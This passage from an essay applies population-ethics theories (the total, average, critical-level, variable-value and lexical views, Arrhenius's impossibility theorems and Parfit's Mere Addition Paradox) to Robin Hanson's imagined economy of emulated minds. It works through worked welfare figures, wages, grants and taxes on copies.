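| Larger civilisation | Its total welfare compared with the small one's | Average quick answer | Average considered answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at 90 | 90 times as much | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 people at 70 | 70 times as much | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 people at 50 | 50 times as much | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million people at 50 | 500 times as much | 2.87 | 3.49 |
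| 1 billion people at 50 | 500,000 times as much | 2.91 | 3.55 |

Participants were willing to accept slightly less happiness per person for a much larger population, but on average they preferred a thousand blissful people to a billion people with a happiness level of 50. Making the larger population ten thousand times bigger moved the average answer by less than 0.3 of a point. Huemer would expect this from people who can't grasp large numbers, but we would also expect it from people who understand the numbers and care more about quality of life.

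Other results also give Huemer mixed support. When people thought harder, they moved towards the larger total, which suggests that their first reaction was partly a mistake, but they still preferred the small civilisation to a billion people at 50. In a related experiment, fewer than half of the participants recognised that 4,000 people at 60 and 6,000 people at 40 have the same total welfare, but those who did also preferred the smaller, happier group.

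A welfare of 50 is halfway to the greatest bliss imaginable, so people probably weren't mistaking these lives for bad ones. They might make that mistake with lives near zero. The researchers excluded about a quarter of those who signed up for the comparison of civilisations because they failed a question about what zero meant. Most of those excluded thought that someone at zero would be extremely unhappy. The researchers didn't test Parfit's extreme case, but they think people would probably also prefer a small population at 100 to an enormous one at 1.

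People's answers may also depend on which options they see. An Unjournal reviewer of *Population ethical intuitions* suggested testing whether people change their minds when a third population becomes available, or when they learn where their principles lead. In another online experiment, 543 people endorsed general principles about population and then judged particular cases. When the two conflicted, they were more likely to give up the principle than to change their verdict on the case. Huemer instead recommends keeping the principles and giving up the verdict on Z.

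### The 2021 statement

Many philosophers used to think that any acceptable theory of population ethics had to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021), Zuber, Venkatesh and 27 colleagues, a group that includes many of the best-known researchers in the field, agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion. They also agree that a theory's other properties matter and may be decisive, and that we shouldn't doubt that ethics makes sense just because the conclusion follows from many plausible principles.

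They don't say the Repugnant Conclusion is true, and they disagree about why avoiding it shouldn't be a test of a theory for ranking populations. Some accept Huemer's reasons for distrusting our intuitions. Others doubt that we can say what a life worth living is before we have such a theory. They also quote Parfit, who in 2017 called his own earlier reasoning a "mistake", because we can't reject strong arguments just by calling their conclusions implausible.

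In the online discussion *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary for population ethics* (2021), one reader complained that the statement had "a problematic whiff of an appeal to authority". Another asked how anyone could know that thirty equally prominent people wouldn't sign the opposite. Dean Spears, a co-author, replied that the paper defends a substantive claim, and that joint statements are common in fields such as climate research. The critics are right that 29 people who chose to sign are not a survey of the profession. But the claim they signed is modest, and it is more persuasive because they reached it for such different reasons.

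One of those routes is less reassuring when applied to emulations. Some scholars point out that real populations are limited, so following a theory that implies the Repugnant Conclusion may never mean choosing anything repugnant in practice. But copying could produce far larger populations than birth ever has, and much faster. The number of emulations would still be limited, but deciding whether to create them would be closer to Parfit's imaginary case than most decisions about population are.

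The statement means that nobody can dismiss the total view just because it might favour Hanson's world. But it is not evidence that total wellbeing in that world would be high.

### Judging the future by its manners

These arguments all assume that welfare matters, but people may judge the distant future mostly by something else. In *Choices*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson discusses how we might evaluate the emulations' era and cites research in which people imagined life in 2050. He says they cared mainly about how warm and moral people would be then, and little about population, pleasure, wealth or poverty. He suspects that people talk about the far future partly to make a good impression by showing respect for ordinary standards of good behaviour.

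The research supports a narrower claim. *Collective futures* (Bain, Hornsey and colleagues, 2013) reports eight studies with 595 people. Participants imagined, for example, that by 2050 the world had limited climate change or marijuana had become legal, and predicted how society would be different. The researchers then compared those predictions with whether participants supported the change now. Only the expectation that people would be kinder and more honest was consistently associated with support. But none of the studies included a future of mass poverty, so people might care a great deal about poverty if they expected it to be extreme. In *What About The Future Matters?*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson himself criticised the small number of cases and the statistics. He also called the result "pretty sad", because people in the future will care about much more than how nice they are.

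If people judge emulations mainly by their warmth, Hanson's world might do quite well. Employers would have good reason to copy people who are honest and easy to work with, and a clan whose members cheated customers would soon lose business. But a worker can be kind to everyone she meets and still be miserable, so people who use this standard might approve of a city full of unhappy emulations.

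## How do total, average and critical-level views rank such a world?

Ranking worlds by welfare requires a rule for combining everyone's welfare into one figure. The total view adds it up, which leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. The average and critical-level views avoid that conclusion, and they can rank a world full of poor emulations far below a smaller world with no emulations.

### Two worlds

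In world S, ten billion humans have a welfare of 60 and there are no emulations. In world E, ten billion humans have a welfare of 80 because the economy is much richer. World E also has ten trillion emulations with a welfare of 2, which means their lives are barely worth living.

Let *N* be the number of people in a world and *Q* their average welfare. On the total view, the world's value is *N* × *Q*, and on the average view it is *Q*. On the critical-level view, we subtract a fixed amount *k*, the critical level, from each person's welfare before adding, so the value is *N* × (*Q* − *k*). A life at exactly *k* adds nothing, and a life below *k* reduces the world's value, even if the person is glad to be alive. If *k* is zero, this is the same as the total view. The table uses *k* = 5.

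| View | World S | World E | Better world | What would reverse the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 600 billion | 20,800 billion | E | Emulation welfare below −0.02 |
| Average | 60 | About 2.08 | S | Emulation welfare above 59.98 |
| Critical-level (*k* = 5) | 550 billion | −29,250 billion | S | Emulation welfare above 4.98, or a critical level below 2.02 |

The emulations supply 20,000 billion of E's total welfare, and the humans only 800 billion. With a critical level of 5, each emulation counts as −3, so together they lower E's value by 30,000 billion.

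The figures in the last column come from dividing the humans' gain among the emulations. Each human is 20 points better off in E than in S, and E has a thousand emulations for every human, so the gain is worth 0.02 points per emulation. On the total view, that gain can make up for emulation lives as bad as −0.02. On the critical-level view, E is better than S whenever an emulation's welfare is above *k* − 0.02.

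### How easily the rankings reverse

The average view's ranking would reverse only if the emulations lived almost as well as the humans in S, at least if these are the only people who count. The other two rankings depend on a couple of points of welfare. Estimates of the neutral point in the surveys described earlier differed by more than half the length of the scale, so nobody could confidently tell an emulation at 2 from one at −1. If the emulations are at −1, E's total is −9,200 billion, and the total view ranks E far below S.

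Some emulations could also fare far worse than the average. Suppose most have a welfare of 2, but thieves have stolen some files and torture the copies, whose welfare is −100. E still has a higher total than S if 198 billion emulations are tortured, but not if 199 billion are. The total view therefore ranks E above S until about one emulation in fifty is being tortured.

We would also have to choose without knowing how the emulations will fare. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2025), in *Population ethics under risk*, point out that most policies that affect population size have uncertain results, while most work in population ethics compares outcomes as if we knew them. A natural extension of the total view is to compare expected totals. If the emulations are equally likely to have a welfare of 2 or −2.1, E's expected total is 300 billion, half of S's certain total. The bad case is only slightly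 worse than the good case is good, but multiplied by ten trillion people, that difference is enough to rank S above E.

### The average view and everyone who has ever lived

If E contained only its ten billion humans, average welfare would be 80. Adding the ten trillion emulations harms none of these humans, and every emulation has a life worth living, but the average falls to 2.08. Adding ten billion people at −75 instead would lower it only to 2.5. The average view therefore implies that it would be better to create ten billion people in terrible misery than ten trillion who are mildly content.

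Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, named this kind of result the Sadistic Conclusion: adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good lives. The average view also goes wrong when everyone is suffering. If a data centre holds a million tortured copies with welfare of −50 each, adding another million at −49 raises the average. Parfit made the same point with a story about tyrants who torture nearly everyone but will torture our children slightly less than they torture us, in which case the average view implies that we ought to have the children.

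The average view can also give too little weight to the number of happy people. The survey *Population Ethics* notes that, on this view, a world with one extremely happy person is better than a world with ten billion people who are just slightly less happy. It adds that very few moral philosophers accept the view.

A less obvious problem is that each world contains, besides S or E, everyone who lived before it and perhaps creatures elsewhere that we can't affect. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, call these the background population and show that it can completely change the average view's rankings.

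Suppose the background population has *M* members with average welfare *b*, and we add *N* people with average welfare *Q*. The overall average changes by *N* × (*Q* − *b*) / (*N* + *M*). If *M* is enormous, *N* + *M* is nearly the same whichever world we choose, so the ranking depends on *N* × (*Q* − *b*). This is the critical-level formula with *b* as the critical level.

Tarsney and Thomas estimate that the background population includes about 100 billion humans who have ever lived and, very conservatively, 6.6 × 10^17 wild mammals. For the mammals, they assume that at least 100 billion were alive at any time in the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out, and that a tenth of them died each year. Even if we count each mammal for less, in proportion to its lifespan and number of cortical neurons, the total is about ten trillion.

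The next table shows the average view's verdict if past creatures had an average welfare of zero.

| Background population | Average with S | Average with E | Better world |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 2.08 | S |
| 100 billion (past humans) | 5.45 | 2.06 | S |
| 10 trillion (past mammals, counted for less) | 0.06 | 1.04 | E |
| 6.6 × 10^17 (past mammals, counted equally) | 0.0000009 | 0.00003 | E |

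The ranking reverses once the background population passes about 287 billion. With a very large background population, the ranking depends on whether past creatures had an average welfare above or below 2.02, the same figure as in the critical-level calculation. A supporter of the average view would therefore have to estimate the welfare of past animals before judging a world of emulations. Tarsney and Thomas think the average was probably close to zero, since most small animals die young, and perhaps slightly negative. If it was −1, adding emulations at −0.5 would be an improvement on the average view.

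An average view could ignore the past by counting only people whose lives we can still affect, but Tarsney and Thomas argue that this would lead people who share the view to work against each other. Suppose a planner can create either one person at welfare 0, who will die before a second planner takes over, or one person at −1, who will live under the second planner. The second planner will then create either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If the person at 0 was created and has died, the second planner will create the person at 6. If the person at −1 is alive, the second planner will create the three people at 5, because that gives an average of 3.5 instead of 2.5. Foreseeing this, the first planner creates the person at −1, since an average of 3.5 is better than the average of 3 from people at 0 and 6. But both planners would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at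 5.

Ignoring the past might not help anyway. At least a trillion wild mammals will live in the next century, and Tarsney and Thomas argue that most of our choices will hardly affect how many there are at each level of welfare. Their argument is weaker for a world of emulations, since an economy that doubles every month would probably change those numbers.

They also describe how someone could exploit the average view. If people in our galaxy held that view and people in Andromeda held the total view, the Andromedans could create vast numbers of small, short-lived animals with bland lives and send us proof. The average welfare of the universe would then be close to zero, and we would start making the choices the Andromedans wanted. Doing this with copied emulations that had dull, brief lives would take far fewer resources.

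### The price of a critical level

The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson defend a critical level above zero. On their view, a life can be good for the person living it without making the world better. This blocks the Repugnant Conclusion, because adding people whose welfare is below the critical level subtracts value, however many there are. It also implies that the world could be better without a contented emulation whose life is worth living.

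The critical-level view also leads to the Sadistic Conclusion. With a critical level of 5, one emulation tortured at −95 counts as −100, while 34 contented emulations at 2 count as −102, so adding the tortured one would be better. On the scale of world E, adding 299 billion emulations at −95 would be better than adding the ten trillion at 2. Raising the critical level makes the problem worse. At a level of 20, adding one tortured emulation is better than adding seven contented ones.

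Arrhenius points out that, on this view, a world can also get worse when it has more people and they are all better off. Suppose a million emulations each have a welfare of 2. The price of computers then halves, which in the economy described earlier raises the number of workers to four million, and engineers find a harmless edit that raises everyone's welfare to 3. Total welfare rises from 2 million to 12 million, average welfare rises too, and everyone is equally well off. But with a critical level of 5, the group's value falls from minus 3 million to minus 8 million.

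A defender can reply that if each life at 2 makes the world slightly worse, then enough of them must together be worse than one terrible life. Arrhenius mentions that the philosopher Erik Carlson doubts that the Sadistic Conclusion is so unacceptable. But the defender's reply doesn't explain why a life its owner is glad to have should make the world worse at all.

A critical level only moves the sharp edge at zero to a different welfare level. Thornley (2022), in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, imagines two lives that differ only by a gumdrop's worth of pleasure and a hangnail's worth of pain. If the critical level falls between them, enough lives of the better kind are better than any paradise, and enough of the worse kind are worse than any hell. With a critical level of 5, ten trillion emulations at 5.1 count for more than ten billion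 people at 100, but at 4.9 they make E worse than S.

### Lives that last an hour

The figures so far ignore how short most emulations' lives would be. Together, 700,000 happy copies that each last an hour have a total welfare of 100, the same as one happy person who lives to 80. But on the average view, replacing that person with the copies lowers the world's value from 100 to 0.00014. Although nobody is ever unhappy, with a critical level of 5 the value falls from 95 to about minus 3.5 million.

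The critical-level and average rankings therefore depend on whether deleting a copy ends a life, while the total ranking often does not. If the copy is an episode in its original's life, as Hanson's emulations believe, this enormous loss disappears.

Another solution is to count hours instead of lives. Tarsney and Thomas note that weighting lives by their length seems natural if moral concern applies to stages of a life rather than whole lives. A critical level of 5 for an eighty-year life would shrink in proportion for an hour-long one, and the 700,000 copies would then together be worth 95, the same as the single long life.

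### Compromises between size and average

Variable-value views combine the total and the average. In a version by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, the first person counts fully, and each further person counts for a fixed fraction of the one before. The value of a world is this adjusted number of people multiplied by their average welfare. The adjusted number approaches a ceiling as the population grows, so the view ranks small populations much as the total view does and huge ones much as the average view does.

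Whether E or S is better then depends on the ceiling. If it is 100 billion people, S has a value of about 571 billion and E 208 billion. If it is a trillion people, S has a value of about 597 billion and E about 2,078 billion. The ranking reverses at a ceiling of roughly 284 billion, and it is hard to justify choosing a ceiling on one side of that figure rather than the other.

Ng's view also leads to the Sadistic Conclusion. Arrhenius's example starts with one person at welfare 100, and each new person counts for nine-tenths as much as the one before. Adding two people at 1 gives a value of about 92, while adding one person at −1 gives about 94. Tarsney and Thomas show that variable-value views also work like critical-level views when the background population is large, so the long-dead shrews affect these rankings too.

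The philosopher Theodore Sider described a different compromise, in which the best-off person counts fully, the next best-off counts for a bit less, and so on. On this formula E is always better than S, since its best-off people have 80 instead of 60 and the emulations add a little more. But the formula can also rank an unequal population above an equal one with more total welfare. If each person counts for half as much as the one before, two people at 10 have a value of 15, while one person at 13 and one at 5 have a value of 15.5. Sider rejected the formula for this reason.

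### Worlds that can't be ranked

Some philosophers replace the single critical level with a range. On these views, one world is better than another only if it is better at every critical level in the range. Thornley gives the example of one person at welfare level 5 and three people at level 2. The three-person population is better at a critical level of 0, by 6 to 5, but the one-person population is better at a critical level of 4, by 1 to −6. If the range includes both critical levels, neither population is better, and they aren't equally good either.

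If the range runs from 0 to 5, S and E can't be ranked, because E is better at 0 and S is better at 5. The same is true of any range with levels both above and below 2.02. S is better under a range from 3 to 8, and E is better under a range from 0 to 2.

Supporters disagree about what it means for a life to fall within the range. John Broome thinks it is indeterminate whether adding the life improves the world. Wlodek Rabinowicz and Mozaffar Qizilbash think the worlds with and without it are on a par, meaning that neither is better but they aren't equally good either, as might be true of two very different artists.

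This seems a sensible response to lives that are neither clearly worth adding nor clearly regrettable, but Thornley objects that it makes neutrality too greedy. With a range from 0 to 5, about 67 billion emulations at 2 are enough to cancel the humans' gain of 20 points each, so we can't rank the two worlds. Yet if adding an emulation is neither good nor bad, we might expect that gain to make E better. The emulations can also cancel a loss, since the two worlds would still be incomparable if the humans in E were at 40 instead of 80.

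A milder kind of sadism also remains. With the same range, adding ten trillion emulations at welfare level 2 is neither better nor worse than adding 299 billion tortured ones at −95. This is some improvement on a single critical level of 5, under which adding the ten trillion is worse.

Johan Gustafsson avoids this by describing the lives differently. He thinks that some lives are neither good, bad nor exactly neutral for the people living them, and that only these lives fall within the range. An emulation at 2 would then have one of these lives, not a good life that the theory fails to count. *Population Ethics* calls such lives "meh", and finds this view less open to severe objections than the alternatives. But the view implies only that a paradise isn't worse than an enormous crowd of meh lives, so it can't support someone who feels sure that the paradise is better.

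Thornley's own proposal is that there is often no exact rate at which pleasures make up for pains. Suppose an emulation gets 10 units of satisfaction from its work and suffers 8 units of stress, and each unit of stress cancels somewhere between 1 and 1.5 units of satisfaction. Its welfare is then anywhere from −2 to 2, and with ten trillion such workers, E can't be ranked against S. If the job is calm, with only one unit of stress, the welfare is at least 8.5, and E is clearly better. This version rightly attributes the uncertainty to the mix of stress and satisfaction in a working life, which is hard to sum up in a single number.

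The details of these theories are still changing. In *The structure of critical sets*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025) show that two common ways of using such ranges don't always agree, though earlier writers had treated them as equivalent. In *Population ethics with thresholds*, they propose a new family of rankings that combine a critical level with thresholds. For example, with a critical level of 2, E beats S by 200 billion, but a large enough threshold would make the two worlds incomparable.

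### Goods that no quantity can outweigh

On a lexical view, some number of excellent lives is at least as good as any number of lives that are merely all right. Such a view can favor E, despite the emulations' drab lives. Suppose lives above 50 outrank all lesser ones. The humans are at 80 in E and 60 in S, so E has the better excellent lives, and its emulations add at least a little value. If the humans in E were at 59.9, S would be better, however many contented emulations E contained.

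Thornley, in *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*, argues that a lexical view must imply either that some good life is better than any number of slightly worse lives, much as in the pinprick case described earlier, or that a great many populations can't be ranked against each other. He considers both results unattractive and suggests that we might reasonably prefer the Repugnant Conclusion to either.

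### What Arrhenius proved

Every view so far has a serious drawback, and Arrhenius proved in 2000 that this is unavoidable. His argument begins roughly as follows. Suppose we reject the Repugnant Conclusion and hold that ten billion people at 80 are at least as good as any number of people at 2.1. Now add ten trillion emulations at 2 to the ten billion. This mixed world has an average of 2.08. A world of the same size with everyone at 2.1 has more welfare and shares it equally, so it should be at least as good as the mixed world. But we have already held that the ten billion alone are at least as good as everyone at 2.1. So adding the emulations didn't make the world better, even though they have good lives and nobody else is worse off.

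To get from there to the Sadistic Conclusion, Arrhenius needs three more assumptions. The first is that a world is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is better off than anyone in the other. The second is that if adding some badly off people is bad, adding more people who are even worse off is at least as bad. The third is that a single slightly bad life can't outweigh any number of excellent ones. Together, these imply that adding bad lives is sometimes better than adding good ones. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must accept the Repugnant Conclusion, favour inequality even when it lowers total welfare, or give up one of the three assumptions.

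That proof left two ways out. We could accept the Repugnant Conclusion, as Huemer does, or say that some worlds can't be ranked. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, closes both with a stronger theorem. It doesn't require a theory to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion or to rank every pair of worlds. Instead, it uses five conditions:

| Condition | What it requires, roughly |
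|---|---|
| Egalitarian Dominance | If two worlds are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, that world is better |
| General Non-Extreme Priority | Large gains for enough people can make up for a slight loss to one person |
| Non-Elitism | Lowering one person slightly can be worthwhile if it raises enough worse-off people to the same level |
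| Weak Non-Sadism | Some amount of suffering is bad enough that adding it is never better than adding good lives |
| Weak Quality Addition | Adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives along with any number of barely good ones |

No theory satisfies all five. The total view fails the last one because it leads to what Arrhenius calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Ten billion people at welfare 100 have a total welfare of 1,000 billion. Ten billion people at −100, plus 1.1 trillion emulations at 2, have a total of 1,200 billion, so the total view ranks the world with the tortured people higher. Someone could accept the ordinary Repugnant Conclusion and still reject this one if they think suffering matters more than mild contentment. The average view and positive critical-level views avoid the Very Repugnant Conclusion but fail Weak Non-Sadism.

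The theorems don't show that one ranking of S and E is as good as another, since we may be much surer of some conditions than of others. Thomas (2018) also argues, in *Some possibilities in population axiology*, that some of the theorems use a condition that is meant to express a concern for equality but doesn't capture it well, and that others assume too much about the structure of welfare. Arrhenius's 2011 proof, for example, needs a finite number of small steps between an excellent life and a drab one. Arrhenius replies that even if welfare varies continuously, we can pick out steps as small as we like. A defender of lexical views can still deny that any finite number of small steps would lead from the excellent life to the drab one.

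A ranking can avoid both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusions if it only has to meet weaker conditions. Sakamoto (2025), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, constructs one that does. It treats everyone alike, counts any gain that harms nobody as an improvement, and never ranks a world lower because welfare was transferred from a better-off person to a worse-off one. The value of a world is the sum of two parts. The first rises with total welfare but never passes a ceiling. The second is the geometric mean of welfare, a kind of average that a few low values pull down sharply, and it drops to zero if anyone has a welfare of zero or less.

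If the ceiling is low, S is better than E, because its geometric mean is 60 and E's is about 2. But if one of the ten billion people in S has a life at zero, the second part of S's value disappears and E is better. Sakamoto acknowledges that one such person can greatly reduce a world's value, and proves that the two conclusions become unavoidable again if we require that large enough gains for everyone else could make up for adding that person. Among ten billion people, at least one is almost certain to have a life that isn't worth living, so in practice his formula would rank E above S, as the total view does.

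## Do rich humans living beside the workers change the verdict?

Most of Hanson's emulations would be poor, but they would share the world with billions of biological humans, many of them rich. Hanson argues that we should welcome the emulations because they would add trillions of lives worth living to those of billions of humans "who would exist anyway". On this account, no one seems to have grounds for complaint, since the humans live about as well as before and the emulations have lives worth having.

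Parfit had already shown that this kind of harmless-looking addition leads to a conclusion most people reject.

### The Mere Addition Paradox

Imagine three worlds. In A, ten billion humans each have a welfare of 60. In A+, those humans still have 60 each, and there are also ten trillion emulations with a welfare of 2 each. In B, the same humans and emulations each have a welfare of 3.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argued that most of us would make three judgments about worlds like these. A+ isn't worse than A, since it only adds people whose lives are worth living. B is better than A+, because the emulations gain 10,000 billion points in total while the humans lose only 570 billion, and everyone ends up equal. But B is worse than A, where everyone lives well. If A is better than B, and B is better than A+, then A must be better than A+, which contradicts the first judgment. Parfit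 called this the Mere Addition Paradox.

In his own example, the two groups are the same size, and people in B live about four-fifths as well as people in A. With a thousand emulations for every human, a single round of sharing brings everyone down almost to the neutral level.

Huemer's argument for the Repugnant Conclusion is similar, but its first premise is that the larger world is better. Parfit claims only that it isn't worse, so his paradox is also a problem for people who see no value in creating happy lives.

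Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, defends the first judgment by imagining that the extra people live in agony and their torturers won't let them die. We would all say it would have been better if they had never existed, but few of us could honestly say that about people whose lives are well worth living and whose existence hurts nobody. Anyone who denies the second judgment, that B is better than A+, seems to think that a loss to the best-off matters more than a larger gain to the worst-off. Parfit calls this the Elitist View and expects most people to reject it.

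Derek Parfit counts an addition as "mere" only if the extra people have lives worth living, affect nobody else, and exist without any social injustice. To meet the last two conditions, he set his example before anyone had crossed the Atlantic. One group lives in Europe, Asia and Africa, another lives less well in the Americas, and neither knows the other exists. Humans and emulations, by contrast, would know about each other, and the humans would live off what the emulations produce.

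### How well would the humans do?

Caplan calls Hanson's scenario "very bright" for biological humans. He doubts that the emulations would be conscious, but thinks their lives would be "hard, if not hellish" if they were. Caplan (2011) earlier summed up the scenario as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", referring to the economist Julian Simon, who argued that population growth makes people richer. Wages would fall for everyone, but humans would also own land, capital and huge numbers of robots.

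On Econlib, Caplan objects to Hanson's description of these humans as marginalised. He says nobody would call foragers and subsistence farmers marginalised if they owned 90 per cent of today's financial assets and housing, however few of them ran companies. Hanson replies on Overcoming Bias that he borrowed the word from his audiences. He says they disliked the idea that humans would no longer be central, even when they understood that humans could own most of the emulations' world for a while.

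ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism* points out that the slogan really means plenty for capital and subsistence for labour, as Karl Marx predicted. This is a good correction, because a human translator with no savings is in the same position as an emulated one, except that she also needs food and a home. A reader of Caplan's 2011 post added that land rents would rise enormously. Even if factories could make food using hardly any land, humans would still need somewhere to live, and renters might not be able to afford it.

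In 1994, Hanson said that most humans would gain only if they held a mixture of assets, including shares in the firms that lend to emulations, and if a large part of the emulations' wages went towards repaying those loans. He also expected some people to fail to diversify and then demand that politicians fix the mistake.

An average can hide these losses. In the comparison of worlds S and E, humans rose from 60 to an average of 80. That average would be the same if eight billion of them reached 95 and the other two billion fell to 20.

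The owners' welfare might also grow less than their wealth. Caplan complains on Econlib that Hanson barely discusses how happy humans would be, how many children they would have, or how they would compete for status. A retired human lawyer could have a hundred times her old income and still miss having clients who needed her.

### Who loses when a copy arrives?

Parfit's second condition, that the extra people affect nobody else, fails in the economy described earlier, where 10,000 workers each earn 1,000 a year. One more copy adds about 1,000 to output and earns about 1,000, but it also lowers every other worker's wage by about 0.05. Together, those workers lose about 500 a year, which goes to the owners of land and machines.

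Every later copy also moves money from existing workers to owners. Once there are a million workers, each of the first hundred earns 9,900 a year less than before. Those hundred, and any human who depended on a wage, would have been richer if the later copies had never existed.

Parfit considers the objection that his argument is a trick, because the original group has become worse off by the time we reach B. He answers that we needn't think of anyone as the original group, since we can suppose that A+ is how things have always been and ask whether it would have been better if the worse-off group had never existed. This answers the objection in his example, where the extra people in A+ don't make the others worse off, but it doesn't help the early emulations, who lose most of their pay before anyone shares anything.

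However, restoring the first hundred workers' incomes would cost only 990,000 a year, 1 per cent of the 99 million the owners gain. If the owners paid that, and also compensated the humans who had lost their wages, nobody would be poorer because of the later copies. But nothing in the market makes the owners pay. Hanson observed in 1994 that political systems have often failed to make deals of this kind, partly because the losers are hard to identify.

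*Dulling the Bite of Mere Addition*, a forum post, describes a way to avoid the competition. Robots that feel nothing would do all the work and use what they produce to run happy emulations. The emulations wouldn't work, so they wouldn't lower anyone's wage. They also wouldn't need to suffer, since their feelings wouldn't have to motivate them to do anything. This is much closer to mere addition. But the post concedes that robots trying to create as many happy lives as possible would choose the smallest minds that counted. The scenario is also very different from Hanson's economy, where lenders pay for emulations because of the work the emulations do.

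### Exploitation and standing

Humans and emulations could exploit each other, unlike Parfit's separated groups. The emulations could be exploited even if they are better off working than not existing. For example, if a ship's captain demands a drowning sailor's house in return for a rescue, the sailor gains from the deal, but the captain still takes unfair advantage of him.

The captain can ask for so much because nobody else is there to help. Emulations would have many possible employers, who would compete until they paid each worker what one more worker adds to output. But with a million workers, output is 200 per worker and the wage is only 100. The other 100 goes to the owners of land and machines, so the charge of exploitation depends largely on whether those owners deserve that share.

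Hanson writes that humans could keep substantial wealth because they "originally owned everything from which the em economy arose". But an economy that doubles every month is 4,096 times as large after a year, so emulations would have built nearly all of it. A defender could reply that investors are entitled to their returns, as shareholders are today. An emulated surgeon might answer that she remembers making some of those investments herself. The only reason she doesn't own them is that the human she was copied from kept them.

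The two groups may also have very different legal and social standing. Caplan (2016) expects humans to treat emulations worse than they treat other mammals, and more like characters in video games. He thinks people lose sympathy for something that looks human as soon as they learn it is a machine inside. In *Hanson's Predictions*, he also doubts that emulations would form clans, because they would belong to their human owners' teams. Hanson expects something more like the relationship between workers and retirees today. In *Fuller on Age of Em*, he describes the two groups as living in peace and sharing financial, legal and political institutions.

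If emulations are conscious and Caplan is right about how humans would treat them, the injustice is obvious. If Hanson is right, humans and emulations would have equal rights but unequal wealth, which is harder to judge.

Parfit thought two unequal groups could live in one society without injustice. He imagined that the people in one group are worse off because they are deaf and nobody can cure them. It is hard to believe that these people should never have existed. But if somebody found a cure, and the hearing group would lose less by providing it than the deaf group would gain, using it would clearly be an improvement. An emulation's poverty seems curable, because the humans could give it money.

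Parfit also changed his mind about inequality. In 1984 he wrote that inequality makes an outcome worse when it is between existing people, but not when it results from mere addition. Parfit (1996), in *Acts and Outcomes*, withdrew this distinction, saying he should not have claimed that the badness of inequality could depend on how it came about. On his later view, A+ could be worse than A in one respect even if nobody had treated the emulations unfairly.

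That doesn't make A+ worse overall. In another version of the paradox, everyone in the smaller population would be better off in the larger one, as Hanson hopes humans would be. Parfit found it very hard to deny that this benefit matters more than the extra inequality. But the argument works only if everyone gains, so it fails if two billion humans fall to 20.

The philosopher Robert Adams thinks Parfit relies too heavily on keeping the groups apart, using their isolation to defend A+ and then removing it to reach B. Grover reports in *Mere addition and the best of all possible worlds* that Adams believes adding worse-off people makes an outcome worse unless the groups are isolated. Emulations would never be isolated from humans, so anyone who agrees with Adams can reject the first step of the argument.

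### What happens if the humans share?

Moving from A+ to B requires raising the emulations' welfare at the humans' expense. Parfit assumes that people's happiness rises and falls with their share of resources, but this assumption fails when copying is free.

Suppose a government taxes the owners and gives every worker 20 a year. Each of the million workers now has 120 a year and costs 100 to run. A new copy would receive the grant too, so lenders start copying again. They stop when the wage falls to 80, because the wage plus the grant then just covers the running cost. There are now about 1.56 million workers, and each has 100 a year, the same as before the grant.

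| Policy | Workers | Wage | Wage plus grant | Left for the owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grant | 1 million | 100 | 100 | 100 million |
| Grant of 20, free copying | 1.56 million | 80 | 100 | 93.75 million |
| Grant of 50, free copying | 4 million | 50 | 100 | Nothing |
| Grant of 50, copying limited | 1 million | 100 | 150 | 50 million |

With free copying, a grant of 50 takes everything the owners have and makes no worker richer. It pays for three million more workers instead. On the total view, adding them would be good if their lives were worth living. But the grant just adds people again, this time at the humans' expense, whereas in Parfit's step from A+ to B the people who are already badly off gain.

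The government could instead pay the grant of 50 a year only to the million workers alive on a certain date, and not to later copies. A new copy would still earn only what it cost, so the grant wouldn't make copying more profitable. But most of Hanson's workers are short-lived copies, so most of the recipients would be gone by the end of the day. If their payments then passed to their clans, the clans could spend the money on something other than their workers' welfare.

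Humans would also need much more money than emulations to reach the same welfare. Suppose ten thousand humans own all the land and machines, and share all the economy's income equally with the million workers. Everyone gets about 198 a year. That doubles an emulation's income, but a human would starve on it if food and housing cost 3,000 a year.

Three thousand a year would pay for thirty emulations. If each had a welfare of 2, their total would be 60, the same as one human in world A. If the human cost more than three thousand a year, the total view would favour spending the money on emulations instead. *Repugnance and replacement* notes that many theories would in principle approve of killing humans and replacing them with much happier beings. It names presentism, which counts only people who are alive now, as an exception. But presentism would give no reason to plan to share with emulations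 before they were made, because only the humans would count then. Once the emulations existed, their welfare would count too.

Even if humans don't have to create emulations, they might still be to blame for creating poor ones. Parfit gives an example in which you could save a stranger's arm by making a great sacrifice. You may refuse, and you deserve praise if you do it. But if the same sacrifice could save both of the stranger's arms, it would be wrong to save only one, although you could still refuse to help at all. Similarly, it might be fine to make no emulations, but wrong to make one that works in a grim virtual office if a pleasant office would cost no more. The example is less help in deciding how much humans should share when sharing makes them poorer. It also concerns which choices are right, and Parfit didn't think it solved his paradox about which outcomes are better.

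### Taxing the copies

In 1994 Hanson thought that if voters demanded action, politicians should tax emulations and copies rather than ban them, and give the money to people who would otherwise lose out. He conceded in a footnote that, if each copy counts as a person, this would be "a tax on the poor, paid to the relatively rich".

Suppose the tax is 25 a year per worker. In the long run it cuts the number of workers to 640,000, like the endowment of 25 considered earlier. Each remaining worker earns 125, pays 25 in tax and has 100 left, as before. The government collects 16 million a year, while the owners' income falls by 20 million because fewer people work on their land and machines.

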